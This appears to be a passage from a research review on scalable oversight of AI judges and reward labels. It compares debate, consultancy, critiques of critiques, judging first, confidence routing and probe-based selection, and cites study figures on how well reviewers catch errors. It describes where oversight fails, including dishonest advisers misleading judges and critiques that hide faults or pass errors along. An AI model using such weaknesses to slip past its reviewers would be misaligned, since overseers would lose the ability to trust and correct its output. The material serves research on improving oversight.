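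The readers in these tests were language models. People may respond differently to presentation, because they can lose their place in a long argument in a way that a language model does not. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, 125 people checked a model's reasoning in different formats. They detected 73.5% of errors in ordinary text, 80.6% in an interactive version of the text and 85.6% in an interactive graph.

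Making answers easier to read can also make people too trusting. *HoT* (2025) tested answers with highlights on the facts from the question that the reasoning used. People checked these answers in nearly 25% less time and judged the correct ones more accurately, but the highlights made them more likely to believe wrong answers.

### Opposed critiques

None of these changes helps much when a judge's critique defends a bad answer and leaves out its main fault. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker model decides between them. The model arguing against the bad answer then has an incentive to point out that fault.

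The first human results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 crowd workers 90 seconds to choose between two answers to a question about a story of some 5,000 words. One group saw only the story, a second also saw short quotations chosen to support each answer, and a third saw the story, the quotations and a written argument for each answer. People were most accurate with the quotations and no arguments, and least accurate with the story alone. This fits the later DeepMind result, in which evidence helped fact-checkers but two opposing write-ups did not.

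One possible reason is that the arguments did not answer each other. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added rebuttals and used 16 judges who had done well in a trial. With quotations alone, the judges were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%, and abstained on the rest. When they also saw arguments and rebuttals, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. When the payment scheme made abstaining the better choice unless they were at least 75% sure, the share of wrong choices was about 13% to 14% with or without the arguments. None of these differences was significant.

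Debate did better when judges couldn't read the source. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. The study compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% of the time after consultancy with a human adviser. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the errors in human consultancy arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

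A reward model is usually right much more than half the time, so these averages need adjusting before they say anything about an audit. Michael and colleagues report that dishonest human advisers deceived judges 40% of the time. For the overall figure to be 74%, judges must have been right about 88% of the time with honest ones. Applying these rates to 1,000 verdicts, of which 100 are wrong, gives:

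| What the reviewer reads | Errors caught, of 100 | Correct verdicts overturned, of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser defending the verdict | 60 | 108 |
| A debate about the verdict | 84 | 144 |

Average accuracy is similar (85% and 84%), but the debate exposes 24 more errors. In both cases, about 36% of the verdicts that reviewers dispute are real errors. Reviewers would probably trust an adviser right 90% of the time more than one right half the time, so the figure of 60 may be too high.

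These rates come from human debaters, and the experiment found no such advantage for AI debaters. Judges were right 78% of the time after AI debates and 80% after AI consultancy. The models, which date from 2023, quoted the story less than half as densely as people did, and 35% of what they quoted in debates had already been quoted.

Newer models have done somewhat better. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after reading AI arguments. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single AI adviser lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among people whose prior beliefs were mainstream, the single adviser lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%.

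In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 on little-known scientific and technological topics. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy stayed near 50% among people who heard from a single adviser. Even random answers after the debate would have raised that group's accuracy to about 50%, because each question had two choices and the group started below chance. The final percentages are consistent with 53 correct answers out of 92 after debate and 39 out of 80 after a single adviser, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

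The same study suggests two ways to get more from debate. Letting small groups vote after reading raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%, while having people discuss the debate before giving a final answer did not improve it. A developer could also accept judgements made with high confidence and send the rest to an expert. Across the debate and discussion groups, accuracy was 61.3% overall but 75.0% among the 27.6% of judgements made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100.

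The benefit for people does not carry over reliably to model judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Elasky and colleagues' experiment is the closest of these to reward auditing because it tested debate as a way to produce reward labels, but its judges were also models.

A second adviser has therefore helped people most when they could not inspect the source and would otherwise have relied on one adviser who might be wrong. A reviewer who has only the judge's critique of a long technical answer is in a similar position. Relying on one adviser also seems to become riskier as the adviser becomes more capable. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), judges in experiments by Khan and colleagues agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result.

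Giving a reviewer arguments for both sides may help even if neither side replies to the other. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), giving a model judge two separate one-sided cases closed most of the accuracy gap between a single adviser and a debate, but only debate made the judge more accurate as the arguing models improved.

### Critiques of critiques

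A reviewer who can't assess an answer may be able to assess a critique of it, or a critique of that critique. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* first tested this with people in every role. The 32 participants, all graduates, worked on sets of 64 multiple-choice exam questions. Some answered the questions directly, some first read two people's worked answers, and some first read two answers and two critiques of them.

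Each later reader benefits from more people's work, so the paper also takes a majority vote among several critiques, which pools a comparable amount of work. The last column shows the result.

| Questions | Answering alone | After two answers | After two answers and two critiques | Vote among critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| School mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 86.6% |
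| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 77.1% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 84.9% |

Reading critiques raised accuracy on every set, but accuracy was only 0 to 4 points higher than with a vote, a difference of at most about three questions. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from having more people work on each question. Despite the extra reading, the last person took no longer than someone answering alone, except in mathematics, where they took slightly longer. On the Chinese questions, they took 10 minutes instead of 18.

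The results were less consistent when models wrote the answers and critiques. In three of the four comparisons (two models, each on two subjects), people who assessed critiques were 2 to 8 points more accurate than people who assessed only answers. Adding another level of critique lowered accuracy in those three comparisons and raised it in the fourth.

A chain of critiques can also pass a mistake along. When the researchers gave language models two wrong answers to compare, Gemma 2 9B reached the right answer 13.6% of the time and Qwen2.5 14B did so 1.1% of the time. After two further levels of critique, the rates were 2.7% and 1.3%. The paper doesn't give this breakdown for people. DeepSeek's meta-verifier has a related weakness, since it checks the problems listed in an analysis but not those left out.

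### Asking reviewers to judge first

A critique can narrow a reviewer's search, as it did in the code-review experiment with GPT-4. One remedy is to hide the critique until the reviewer has examined the answer and recorded a judgement. This is a form of "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept advice.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises evidence that, in one-off decisions, cognitive forcing has reduced over-reliance on AI more dependably than explanations have. But it cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three cognitive forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. Zhu and colleagues interpret the research as showing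 that these designs make people rely on AI less without making them better at knowing when to rely on it.

A wrong explanation can still change a reviewer's judgement after they have recorded it, as the headline study by Danry and colleagues showed. Recording a judgement first also gives up most of the time a critique might save. In the earlier timing example, a reviewer without a critique spent 6 minutes on a verdict and caught half of the errors. If they spend another 4 minutes reading and checking a critique, they must catch 83% of the errors to find as many per hour as before.

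A reviewer's first judgement is useful even if they later abandon it. If the system sent every initial disagreement to a second person, the errors that reviewers noticed before reading the critique would not be lost. Nobody appears to have tested this on rewards. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) tests deciding first, but its reviewer is a language model looking for security flaws in code.

### Choosing which verdicts people review

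Choosing more carefully which cases people review can help even if the critiques stay the same. Jain and colleagues accepted their AI fact-checker's verdict on sentences where its confidence was above 62% and gave the other 280, about 15% of the total, to people. The AI alone was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3% when people without AI help settled the 280 by majority vote, and to 91.3% when a later group also saw the search results and quoted evidence.

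The evidence may not account for all of the second improvement. The later group could include people who had taken part before, and practice made raters better. In the final wave, practised raters brought the combined accuracy to 90.3% without help. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold from among those that worked best on these same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

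This kind of routing limits how much human review can improve accuracy, because more than half of the judge's errors were on sentences that reviewers never saw. Even perfect reviewers could have raised overall accuracy to only about 93.5%.

In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) looked for a better way to select cases. Three open models solved maths problems and then judged their own solutions. One method ranked the solutions by the probability the judge gave to "yes, this is correct". The other used a probe trained on the judge's internal activations to predict whether each solution was correct. Each method selected the 5% of solutions it rated least likely to be correct.

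In all six combinations of model and dataset, the probe's selection included a larger share of the errors than a selection based on the judge's own score, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points. The largest gain was for Gemma 3 12B on school maths, where 80 of 1,319 solutions were wrong. The 66 solutions selected with the probe included 39 of the wrong ones, compared with 21 when the judge's score was used. Some gains were smaller partly because only 5% of the solutions were selected. Llama 3.1 8B got nearly half of its competition problems wrong, so 5% of its solutions could include at most about 10% of its errors, and the probe's selection came close to that limit.

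If π is the share of all solutions that are wrong, b the share reviewed, and R the share of the errors that fall within the reviewed set, the error rate among the unreviewed solutions is

π(1 − R) / (1 − b).

In the Gemma example, this gives 0.061 × (1 − 0.487) / 0.95 = 3.3% with the probe and 4.7% with the judge's score. Measures that average over every possible budget can hide such a difference. For one Qwen model, the two methods ranked solutions about equally well overall, but the 5% of solutions selected by the probe contained 9.3 percentage points more of the errors than the 5% selected by the judge's score.

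The probe requires access to the judge's internals and a set of solutions already marked right or wrong. When the researchers trained it on one maths dataset and used it on the other, with different generation settings, it ranked solutions worse than the judge's own score did in five of six cases. The study included no human reviewers, so its error counts hold only if a reviewer would recognise every wrong solution they were shown. A reviewer who recognised 60% of them would find about 23 of the 39 in the Gemma example.

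### Which designs people have tested

| Design | Who used it in the tests | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Locked evidence | Judge models only | Whether irrelevant labels changed verdicts |
| Reflect-and-rephrase, oracle-rephrase | Language-model readers | Telling right answers from wrong ones |
| Opposed arguments | People and models | Choosing the right answer |
| Critiques of critiques | People and models | Answering exam questions |
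| Judging first | Mostly people | Reliance on AI advice |
| Routing by confidence | People | Accuracy of fact-checking |
| Selection by internal probe | Judge models only | Share of errors selected for review |

The designs that change the critique itself, by locking its evidence or adding outside information, have the least evidence from tests with people. Routing has the most relevant human test, because people reviewed another model's verdicts on real AI-written sentences. But its best result came from showing people the evidence without that model's reasoning.
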